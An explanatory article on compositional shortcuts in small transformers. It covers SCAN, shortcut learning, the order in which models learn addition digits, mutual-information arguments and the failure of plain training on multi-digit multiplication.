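# Compositional shortcuts in transformer training, and why final accuracy can hide them

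## How a model can pass a test without learning the rule

A compositional task is one whose answer comes from combining simple steps. Adding two numbers involves adding digits and carrying, and finding the birthplace of an author's mother involves identifying the mother and then looking up where she was born. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can score nearly 100% on new questions of this kind and still fail on others that the same steps would answer. It has then learned a compositional shortcut, a rule that gives the same answers as the true rule on typical questions but different answers elsewhere. Researchers study this on small artificial tasks because they know the complete rule for those tasks and can compute the right answer to any question.

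### What a transformer computes and how it trains

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) makes each digit and sign a separate token, so its models read 349 as three tokens. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises in turn. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for laypeople, calls the vector at a given layer and position an activation.

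Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention lets a position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP processes each position separately, so information can move from one digit to another only through attention. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For an answer of several tokens, a program appends each chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

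Training starts from random parameters. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates which small change to every parameter would lower the average loss, then makes those changes. The standard model of Zhao and colleagues has 6 layers and 10.63 million parameters, and trains on batches of 512 examples.

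The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives on the training examples. Two models that give the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one carries digits correctly and the other uses a cruder method.

Ten million parameters is tiny by current standards, but small models are useful partly because researchers can train many of them quickly. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models of about one million parameters over 1,700 times, and their whole study takes little more than a day on one multi-GPU machine. An artificial task also lets the experimenter control the data. When a model has read much of the internet, it is hard to rule out that its training text included a test question or a close copy. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) adds that ordinary text mixes many skills together, and that in models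 of 1.3 billion parameters, random starting values and data order alone can move accuracy by 2 to 4%. Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes of physics. Real surfaces have friction, and a result from a ten-million-parameter model likewise needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to a large one.

### Two kinds of test

The usual score on these tasks is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right in every token. If the correct sum is 1740 and the model writes 1750, the answer counts as wrong even though three of the four digits are right. A model that had learned every digit except the last, which it guessed, would score about 10%. Zhao and colleagues also record the error rate for each digit to measure this partial progress. A subskill is a part of a task that can be scored separately in this way.

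An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn the same way as the training examples, usually by splitting one data set at random. A compositional test uses combinations of known parts that never occurred together in training. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* that, for such a test to be fair, every basic element and operation in it must also occur in the training data, so that only the combination is new. The new combinations may be the same size as the old ones or longer.

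The best-known early example is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) used in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence word by word. Each command, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", translates into exactly one sequence of actions. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best network translated 99.8% of the unseen ones correctly. They then trained networks on the single command "jump" and all the combinations of "walk", "run" and "look", and tested them on combinations such as "jump twice". The best network translated 1.2% of these correctly. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network translated 20.8% correctly.

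Accuracy on "turn left" reached 90.3%, even though Lake and Baroni held it out in the same way as "jump". They attribute this to the fact that the action for "turn left" also appears in the translations of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action appears only with "jump". They grant that a network trained this way may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added 8 composed "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

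*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), SCAN's creators then criticised their own design in a follow-up. They tested new phrases made only of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and found considerably more systematic behaviour, though they still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. A low compositional score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the rule, but weaker evidence that the model had a reasonable chance to learn it.

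Transformers show the same gap. In one of Valle and Reid's tasks, the model reads a string of nested brackets and writes out the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. They trained models on strings of 32 pairs, all nested exactly 16 deep. The models were right on 99.8% of new strings of that sort, 34.9% of strings with the same depth but other lengths, and 0.0% of strings with other depths. They may have failed at other depths because they had learned to always write sixteen brackets, the number in every correct answer during training. This is a guess from the design of the task, but it fits with the 93.6% accuracy on held-out depths when Valle and Reid trained on many depths and held some out at random.

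The pattern also appears in pretrained models. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with about two billion parameters or more on puzzles about coloured grids. Accuracy dropped sharply when the grids changed size, even though each puzzle's rule stayed the same.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning". Its toy example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.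 At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and testing on similar pictures cannot show which one the network learned. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has the same defect.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training examples, and some of those also pass an in-distribution test. Within this last group, shortcuts fail on data of a different kind and the intended solution succeeds. They concede that for photographs, the "intended" solution depends on who is judging. In arithmetic, every valid question has one right answer, so a shortcut can be defined more precisely as a rule that gives right answers on data like the training data but differs from the task's true rule on other valid inputs. Deciding which inputs are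 valid still takes some judgement. If a model has seen only four-digit numbers, it would be unreasonable to fault it for failing on Roman numerals, but whether it should handle five-digit numbers is debatable.

An ordinary in-distribution test detects memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training answers does badly on new questions. Zhao and colleagues, for example, train on 45,000 examples of comparing two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of such numbers, so a lookup table of that size would cover one pair in 1,800 and leave the model guessing on nearly all the rest. A model that has learned a shortcut passes the same test because the shortcut generalises to new questions.

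A method counts as a shortcut when it gives a wrong answer on some valid input, however natural or odd its steps look to a person. An odd method that always works is therefore not a shortcut. For example, the school method for comparing two numbers starts from the left and stops at the first place where the digits differ. One could instead start at the units and move left, updating the answer at every place where the digits differ and keeping the final one. This does needless work in a strange order, but it is right on every pair.

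Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the standard classification loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Architecture also matters. A convolutional network applies the same filters all over a picture, so it could not have used position to separate stars from moons. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because the extra examples usually contain the same coincidence.

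### A worked example: which number is larger?

Suppose a program draws two numbers uniformly from 1000 to 9999, and a model must say whether the first is greater than, smaller than or equal to the second. One hypothetical rule is to compare the first two digits and answer "greater" if they are the same. The figures below are calculated from this rule, not measured from a trained model.

The first two digits run from 10 to 99, which makes 90 equally likely values, so two numbers share them in 1 pair out of 90. In the other 89 the rule is always right. When the first two digits agree, the last two decide, and these can take 100 values in each number. Of the 10,000 combinations, 100 are exact ties and the other 9,900 split evenly, so "greater" is correct in 4,950 of them, or 49.5%. Overall accuracy is therefore

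89/90 + (1/90 × 0.495) ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%.

The same sum for rules that compare one or three digits gives this:

| Leading digits compared | Pairs that share those digits | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs that share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 | 94.4% | 49.95% |
| 2 | 1 in 90 | 99.4% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 900 | 99.94% | 45.0% |

The overall score rises towards 100% while accuracy on the deciding cases stays at or below 50%. An experimenter who tested the two-digit rule on 1,000 fresh pairs would typically see about six errors, and could easily attribute them to stopping training a little early.

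The loss shows a similar pattern. A model that knew nothing about the two numbers would have a loss of about 0.69 on the answer. One that used only the first two digits, and gave each answer even odds when they matched, would average about 0.008, removing almost 99% of the loss without using the last two digits. The remaining loss comes from pairs that share their first two digits, about 500 of 45,000 drawn uniformly. The shortcut is wrong on about half of those, so these training data are better than those in the case of the stars and moons, where no example separated the rules. Training therefore gives the model a weak incentive to use the last two digits, but only an experiment can show whether a particular transformer will learn to do so.

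A better test is not hard to build. Zhao and colleagues, who trained transformers on this task, note that uniform drawing yields too few hard cases because numbers rarely share leading digits. Their balanced alternative has five equally large groups of pairs, in which the two numbers are guaranteed to share their first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 digits. The two-digit rule would score only 57.8% on these pairs. They also use contrast pairs, in which the two numbers differ in a single digit, such as 5293 and 5273. If that digit is in the tens or units place, the two-digit rule always answers "greater" and is right half the time. These tests are not strictly compositional, since such pairs occasionally appear in uniform training data, but they make the rare cases common enough to affect the score.

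### Looking inside the model

Tests of this kind use only the model's answers, but researchers can also examine its activations. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read some quantity, such as the carry in a sum, from those activations. The logit lens, which *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) credits to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Activation patching, also called causal tracing (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in"; if the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was sufficient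 to produce the difference. Probes and the logit lens show what information is present, while patching tests whether the output depends on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can also mislead when several circuits (sets of components that together carry out one computation) do the same job.

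## Addition: why the leading digit is learned first

In the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a transformer trained on addition learns the units digit last, even though each carry comes from the column on the right, which is why schoolchildren add from right to left.

Their task is to add four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They train their standard 10.63-million-parameter model on one million of these sums, about a millionth of those possible. In the plain format, the model writes the answer normally, as 1740. In the reversed format, it writes the units digit first, as 0471, so it can work out each carry before using it, as in the method taught at school.

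Zhao and colleagues mainly measure digit-wise error. At regular points in training, they put reversed answers back into normal order, pad short ones with zeros, and compare each digit with the correct digit in the same place. The tens error at a given step is the share of test sums with a wrong tens digit. The units, tens and hundreds digits take each value from 0 to 9 equally often, so a model that guesses has an error of 90%. The thousands digit is easier to guess because it runs only from 0 to 3. By calculation, about 46% of the sums lie between 1000 and 1999, so a model that always wrote 1 would be wrong about 54% of the time.

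### From the thousands digit down

In both formats the error falls first for the thousands digit, then for the hundreds, the tens and the units. In the plain format the model learns the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000. In the reversed format the errors drop sharply at four points, and training takes longer overall. Zhao and colleagues see this as a conflict between the order in which the model learns the digits and the order in which it has to write them.

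The same learning order appeared with two other random seeds, with the digits of each input number reversed, and with a scrambled output order (hundreds, thousands, units, tens). It also held when the model added two numbers instead of four.

Zhao and colleagues also treat each answer as a whole number and subtract it from the true sum. They plot these differences on an axis from −800 to 800 for steps 1,000 to 1,800, from −100 to 100 for steps 8,000 to 12,000, and from −20 to 20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000. In all three plots, the differences roughly follow a bell curve around zero. They conclude that the model behaves like an approximation that becomes finer with training, even though it processes numbers only as separate digits.

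Part of this follows from the learning order alone. Suppose a model got the thousands digit right and guessed the other three at random. Its errors would also centre on zero, thinning out towards −999 and 999, with a standard deviation of about 400. Once it had learned the hundreds digit too, its errors would all fall between −99 and 99. The narrowing curve therefore fits both a model that tracks the approximate size of the answer and one that learns separate digits from the left.

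### What one digit reveals about another

To explain the order, Zhao and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) · p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If Y is an exact copy of a uniformly random digit X, the result is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|Z), is the same quantity calculated separately for each value of a third variable Z and then averaged.

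Their theorem concerns four-number sums with uniformly drawn digits. It has three parts:

- Every digit of an input number has positive mutual information with the thousands digit of the answer.
- No single input digit has any mutual information with the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer.
- An input digit does have positive mutual information with the answer digit in its own column once one conditions on the carry leaving that column.

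The second part is the surprising one, since the units digits of the four numbers determine the units digit of the answer. In the proof, a is one input digit, and X is the last digit of the sum of the other three digits in its column and any incoming carry. Because those three digits are uniform, X is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, whatever a is. The same is true of the answer digit, which is the last digit of a + X. A digit from a lower column can affect the answer digit only through the incoming carry, but the column's own digits make the answer digit uniform whatever the carry is. A digit from a higher column has no effect.

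The thousands digit is an exception because the input numbers have no thousands column, so it equals the carry from the hundreds column, with no other digits added to obscure it. By calculation, the chance that the sum reaches 2000 rises from about 19% to about 81% as the first number's hundreds digit rises from 0 to 9. The same change in the tens digit adds about 6 percentage points, and in the units digit about 0.6. A model can therefore predict the thousands digit better straight away from any one hundreds digit.

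The sum of two digits, a + b, shows how a helps predict the last digit once the carry is known. If a is 7 and b is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the last digit of the sum is also equally likely to be any digit, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict it. But if the sum did not carry, b must be 0, 1 or 2, and the last digit must be 7, 8 or 9. If the sum did carry, the last digit is between 0 and 6.

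The amount of information can be worked out exactly. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 55 do not carry. Among these, the last digit s arises in s + 1 ways, and for a given a it takes 10 − a equally likely values. Putting this into the definition gives

log₂ 55 − (2/55) · Σ m log₂ m ≈ 0.426 bits, with m running from 1 to 10.

For the 45 pairs that do carry, the same reasoning gives

log₂ 45 − (2/45) · Σ m log₂ m ≈ 0.423 bits, with m running from 1 to 9.

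The average is 0.55 × 0.426 + 0.45 × 0.423, or about 0.42 bits, compared with exactly 0 when the carry is unknown. The mutual information between a and the carry itself is about 0.28 bits from the start.

This suggests how learning could proceed from left to right. Once a model can predict the thousands digit, which gives the carry out of the hundreds column, each hundreds digit of the input becomes informative about the hundreds digit of the answer. The next carry is harder to find because it requires the hundreds digit of the answer and all four hundreds digits of the input. In 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, the hundreds digits sum to 16 and the answer has a 7 in that place, so the tens column must have carried 1. The hundreds digit of the answer is not enough by itself, and Zhao and colleagues confirm that conditioning on it leaves the mutual information in the tens column at zero.

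A value of zero here means only that single digits carry no signal. The four units digits together determine the answer's units digit, but any three of them give no information about it. The theorem does not prove that gradient descent must have difficulty learning such a combination, so evidence for that has to come from training.

### Removing a digit from training

Zhao and colleagues test the explanation by corrupting one digit of the training answers. If the model can learn the lower digits only after it learns the thousands digit, then replacing the thousands digit with a random number from 0 to 3 should prevent it from learning the lower ones. In other runs, they keep the correct answers but set the loss for one digit to zero, so the model receives no training on that digit. These runs check whether random answers have an effect simply because they add noise to the training. The results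 below are for the reversed format.

| Change to training | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|
| Thousands digit random | Hundreds, tens and units stay at about chance |
| Hundreds digit random | Tens error stays above 20%; the model never learns the units |
| Tens digit random | The model learns the units, hundreds and thousands |
| Units digit random | The model learns all three higher digits without difficulty |
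| No loss on the thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and units errors stay near 90% |
| No loss on the hundreds digit | Tens and units errors stay near 90%; the thousands error falls but remains substantial |

The runs without loss on the thousands digit lasted 800,000 steps, so the failure is unlikely to be a short delay. In the reversed format, the model writes the thousands digit last, so it cannot copy from it while writing the others. Learning to predict that digit must therefore change the model's parameters in a way that helps with the lower digits.

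The model did not always need to learn a digit before learning the one to its right. It still learned the units digit when the tens digit was random. In the plain format, a random hundreds digit only slowed learning. The model learned the tens after about 125,000 steps and the units after about 200,000, roughly five times as long as usual. The thousands digit was the only one that, when made random, kept the model from learning any of the lower digits in both formats.

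### Larger models, scratchpads and two exceptions

Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models, with 20 million and 100 million parameters. Both learned in the same order, from the thousands digit down, but needed more steps than the small one. They then fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it got none of the four-number sums right. After 200,000 steps it had not reached 100% accuracy, but its errors had fallen in the same order.

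Scratchpads, meaning intermediate working that the model writes before its answer, made a large difference to speed. One format regroups the digits by column before the answer:

349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 100(3+1+3+9) + 10(4+0+8+0) + 1(9+2+2+7) = 1740

With this format the model needed about 10,000 steps, compared with roughly 60,000 for the standard model, and still learned the leading digit first. With another format, which also writes out each column's total (here 16, 12 and 20) before the answer, the model needed only about 1,000 steps. It learned the thousands digit first and the other three almost together. The theorem offers a likely reason. A column total such as 16 keeps its tens digit, so a larger input digit always means a larger total, and each input digit carries a direct signal about what the model must write.

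In an encoder-only variant, every position can attend to the whole text so far, including later positions, and after each new digit the model recomputes everything. The higher digits still improved first, and the tens error fell before the units error, but later in training the units error dropped below the tens error.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how the model represents token positions. They replaced the standard model's separate label for each position with rotary embeddings (RoPE) or T5-style biases, both of which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. In the reversed format, these models learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in the usual order but had not learned the units after more than two million steps. Guessing the units digit would limit their exact-match accuracy to about 10%. Learning the higher digits therefore does not guarantee that a model will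 eventually learn the units.

### Why reversed answers helped in another study

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about output order in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained a model of the same design and size to add two numbers of up to three digits. Accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% with plain answers, even with 10,000 training examples, but jumped to nearly 100% at around 2,500 examples when the answers were reversed.

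Lee and colleagues explain that a model which writes the leading digit first needs information from every digit of both numbers before it can begin. In 555 + 444 the leading digit is 9, but in 555 + 446 it is 1, because of a carry that starts in the units. A model that writes the units first needs only two digits and one carry at each step. Lee and colleagues prove both statements, but the proofs only show which algorithms can exist, and gradient descent need not find the simpler one. The models that added four numbers could have used the simpler method in the reversed format, but they still learned the thousands digit first.

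The two studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted how many examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. That count doesn't show which digit the model learned first. A model could learn the leading digit first and still need fewer examples when it writes the answer in reverse. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found something like this in a task with two numbers of up to four digits and reversed answers. While the loss was on a plateau, the model's partial solution was the leading digit.

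Reversal slowed training on the four-number sums but helped in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Many differences between the experiments could explain this. Lee and colleagues added two numbers, used at most a hundredth as many examples, and balanced the training data so that short numbers and different numbers of carries all appeared often. Balancing also breaks the theorem's assumption of uniform digits, so single digits may provide some direct signal in their data. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

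*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another drawback of the plain format. During training, the model sees the correct earlier digits of the answer, and these can give away later ones. In 458 + 247 = 705, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens digit of the answer is 9 without a carry from the units and 0 with one. The hundreds digits add up to 6, but the answer begins with 7, so the tens column must have carried and its digit must be 0. A model could infer the 0 from the 7 without adding the units digits, 8 and 7. When it generates its own answer, it isn't given the correct 7. The paper presents this only as one possible form of cheating, and the shortcut does not apply to the leading digit itself.

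A model trained on reversed answers could score high overall without having learned a rule that works for every digit in every place. Lee and colleagues removed all training sums with a 5 in the units place of an input number but left 5 in the other places, which makes the test compositional. The model scored 93.31% overall but only 66% on sums with a 5 in the units place. About a fifth of random sums are of this kind, so they accounted for nearly all of the model's errors. When the researchers instead removed 500 entire numbers from training, the model scored 100% on sums with those numbers.

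They also replaced the digit sums and carries in a scratchpad with random values, leaving the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. So a model that writes out its working and gives the right answer may have obtained the answer some other way.

### A model that learned the units digit first

A sharper conflict comes from Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers and write the answer in the plain format. The loss fell much faster on the units digit than on the higher digits, which depend on carries.

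Qiu and colleagues also sorted the training sums by what each digit requires. "Base add" cases need only the two digits in the column. "Use carry" cases also need an incoming carry, and in the hardest group the column receives a carry and passes one on. The loss fell fastest on base addition, then on using a carry, and was much noisier on the hardest group. The researchers compare this with people, who also learn easier subtasks before harder ones.

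The finding about carries is compatible with learning from the left. A model could learn the hundreds digit before the tens digit and, for each digit, learn to add the column before it learns to use the carry. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), which also studied a one-layer model, plots the loss for a single answer digit and finds that the model learns to use the carry later than it learns base addition.

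This explanation does not account for the early success on the units digit. The theorem's argument also applies to adding two numbers, because neither number's units digit alone gives any information about the units digit of the answer. If these pairwise signals determined the order of learning, the units digit should have been hard for the one-layer model too. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation either, because the six-layer models of Zhao and colleagues learned the leading digit first when adding two numbers as well.

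The remaining differences are that Qiu and colleagues used one layer, longer numbers, a learning rate ten times lower and batches of 64. The units digit might be easy to learn with two numbers because it depends on only 100 combinations of digits, compared with 10,000 for four numbers. A model can learn a table of 100 entries quickly even if no single digit helps predict the answer. That would explain the one-layer result, but not why the deeper models did not do the same.

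Learning the leading digit first is a robust pattern within one family of models and tasks, but not a general law about transformers and addition. Mutual information gives a good account of why the thousands digit comes first in those models and tasks.

### Does an unusual order mean a wrong rule?

Zhao and colleagues regard learning digits from left to right as a sign that the model is not composing skills as the rules of arithmetic require. They link this to brittleness, and also report that multiplication models learn digits from both ends at once and that sorting models mix up skills they learn together. But an addition model that learns digits in a strange order could still end up with a correct rule.

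Their own tests on unusual sums mostly support this. They chose models that wrote reversed answers and scored above 97% on ordinary test sums, then tested them on three sets of sums that are rare in uniform data. In the "hard carry" set, every column produces the largest possible carry. In the second, all the numbers share their first two digits. In the third, the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1000.

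| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Same first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Answer near a multiple of 1000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Answers near a multiple of 1000 are the hardest for a model that only approximates. In 890 + 109 = 999, every column adds to 9, and adding 1 more would change every digit of the answer. A model that was usually off by a few units would fail many of these sums. The two-number models get 98% of them right, which is clearly worse than they do on the other two sets. Some of the remaining errors may arise because Zhao and colleagues by default sample each token instead of always taking the most probable one.

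*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) shows that small models can also add exactly from left to right. The models' algorithm first sorts each column into one of three classes. A column that adds up to 10 or more always carries, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to 9 is uncertain because it carries only if the column to its right does. The units column is never uncertain because it has no column to its right.

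In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so their carries are uncertain. The units column adds up to 13 and carries, which makes the tens column carry, and then the hundreds column. The answer therefore begins with 1, and the full sum is 1003. In general, the algorithm combines the classes from the left, replacing "uncertain" with the class of the next column to the right, until it has a definite carry for every place. It can then write the leading digit first and get every sum right.

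A shortcut rule for adding two three-digit numbers might find the leading digit from the hundreds and tens columns alone, and assume no carry when both columns add up to 9. Both add up to 9 in 1 out of 100 random sums, and the units column carries in 45% of those, so the rule would get the leading digit right on 99.55% of random sums. It would get it wrong on 555 + 448. According to Quirke and colleagues, an earlier one-layer model had this kind of weakness, reaching 99% accuracy but answering 555 + 446 with 0901.

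To get left-to-right models that added correctly, Quirke and colleagues had to change the training data. They found that the sums early models got wrong were mostly long chains of carries, and added many more of these to the data. Of the 46 models they trained, 29 then made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions. The shortcut and the true rule differed in how models treated columns that add up to 9, and this difference can't be inferred from the order in which the models learned the digits.

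### Do the models compute carries?

Zhao and colleagues calculate the mutual information between an input digit and the model's predicted probabilities, conditional on the carry, and track it through training. When the loss and the digit-wise error drop sharply, the mutual information for the corresponding digit rises to its value in the training data. This measure is based on the model's predictions, so it doesn't by itself show that the model represents carries internally.

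However, this match follows from getting the digits right. A model that gives the correct digit a probability of 1 produces the same pairs of input and output digits as the data, so its mutual information must equal that of the data, whatever method it uses. The experimenters compute the carry in the formula from the numbers, not from the model's activations. They ran the analysis with two definitions of the carry, one that ignores carries arriving from lower columns and one that includes them. The results followed the same pattern with both, so the measure cannot show which definition, if either, the model uses. Zhao and colleagues describe their analysis as black-box and say it does not reveal the circuits.

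Activation patching gives more direct evidence. In four representative models, Quirke and colleagues exchanged activations between sums so that only the deciding carry changed. Only the answer digit that depends on that carry changed, and it stayed the same when the two sums had the same carry. They also tested whether the components they had identified were enough for addition. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components. In a harsher test, which kept the identified components but replaced the other outputs with ones from different sums, it retained 62%.

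Pretrained language models may work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) replaced the activations of the components that handle the units digit during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 347 + 415 = 762. The answer would change to 582 if these components also passed on the carry, and to 572 if they handled only their own digit. The paper concludes that the components for each digit work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

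No one has yet run the corresponding experiment on the models that add four numbers and learn from the thousands digit down. Zhao and colleagues propose combining their training curves with an analysis of the model's internals, which could show whether a carry appears inside the model when the next digit's error begins to fall.

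## Multiplication: why the middle digits are not learned

Multiplying two numbers combines several pairs of digits in each column near the middle of the answer, whereas adding them combines only one pair per column. A small transformer can learn to predict the digits at both ends of the answer without ever learning the middle ones.

### What each digit depends on

Count digits from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers. A partial product is one digit of the first number times one digit of the second, aᵢ × bⱼ. It belongs in column i + j, since tens times hundreds, for example, makes thousands. For column k, long multiplication calculates

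sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

Here cₖ is the answer digit, "mod 10" keeps only the last digit, and rₖ is the carry into the next column. The units column receives no carry.

In 12 × 34, the units column contains only 2 × 4 = 8, so the answer ends in 8 and nothing carries. The tens column contains 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column contains 1 × 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the answer is 408.

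The product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits, c₀ to c₇. The column for c₃ contains four partial products, and the carry into it depends on the six partial products to its right, so ten of the sixteen partial products can affect c₃. Researchers call this a long-range dependency. c₃ is the last digit of the column's total, which can be as high as 350 including the carry.

The outer digits are easier to learn. The units digit depends on only one digit product. The leading digit c₇ depends in principle on all sixteen, but the first digit of each number narrows it to a few values. For instance, the first digits of 8331 and 5015 place their product between 40 million and 54 million, so c₇ is 4 or 5.

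### One architecture, two results

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Each training example gave the question and then the answer, units digit first. The model's exact-match accuracy was below 1%. Its accuracy was about as low on the training examples, so it had not memorised them. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better.

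They then trained the same architecture on the same problems using implicit chain-of-thought training, a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). A chain of thought is written working, like the scratchpads used for addition. For 8331 × 5015, the working begins with 8331 × 5 = 41655, then adds 83310 (8331 × 10) to reach a subtotal of 124965, and so on. The training text includes all of the working at first, then leaves out eight more tokens from the start of it on each new pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remain. After 13 passes, the model answered all 1,000 test questions correctly without writing any working.

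The method also works on a pretrained model. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) reached 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication and 95% on five-digit multiplication.

Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers. The first model failed because ordinary training did not lead it to a solution that its architecture could represent.

### Where training stalls

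Bai and colleagues recorded the loss separately for each answer digit. In the first model, the loss on c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell almost to zero straight away, and the loss on c₂ followed later. The loss on c₃, c₄, c₅ and c₆ levelled off. These four digits still produced gradients, so training kept changing the parameters, but without lowering the loss on those digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the parameters that small changes cannot improve.

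Such a model looks much better when scored digit by digit. If a model gets seven of eight digits right and guesses the other, its exact-match accuracy is only about 10%, but 89% of its digits are right. Bai and colleagues report a digit-level accuracy of about 81% for the model whose exact-match accuracy was about 1%.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If the model knew four digits and guessed the middle four at random, its digit-level accuracy would be 55%. To reach 81%, it would have to get the middle digits right 62% of the time on average. If it got each of them right at that rate, independently of the others, about 15% of whole answers would be right. Either the errors in different digits are linked, or the score, which Bai and colleagues do not define, also counts easy tokens such as separators.

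Bai and colleagues also cite a two-billion-parameter model that levels off at 95% as evidence that larger models have the same problem. The figure comes from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which reports that its largest model got 94.9% of four-digit multiplications entirely right. Bai and colleagues describe the model as fine-tuned, but Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch on 50 million records of mixed arithmetic. The records spell out the steps of long expressions, but in the examples shown, a single product such as 1234 × 7809 is followed directly by its answer.

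| Parameters | Four-digit products right | Five-digit products right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| 100 million | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| 500 million | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 billion | 94.9% | 89.9% |

Even the smallest of these models got far more right than the 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues. Pretrained models also do better than 1% on four-digit multiplication. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), GPT-2 Small reached 29% without any written working, and the larger GPT-2 Medium reached 76%, though they fell to 1% and 2% on five digits. The near-zero score on four digits is therefore specific to one training set-up, and transformers in general can do much better.

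### Inside the model that succeeds

To find out which input digits each model used, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at a time with a random one and measured how much the model's scores for each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 problems for every combination of input and answer position. In the successful model, the answer digits responded to the input digits they depend on. In the failing model, the middle answer digits did not respond as they should to the lower digits of the input. A model cannot calculate the middle of the answer reliably without using those lower digits.

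They also trained a probe to read the column total (sₖ plus the incoming carry, which they call the running sum) from second-layer activations. This number alone determines the digit and the outgoing carry. The probe was much more accurate on the successful model.

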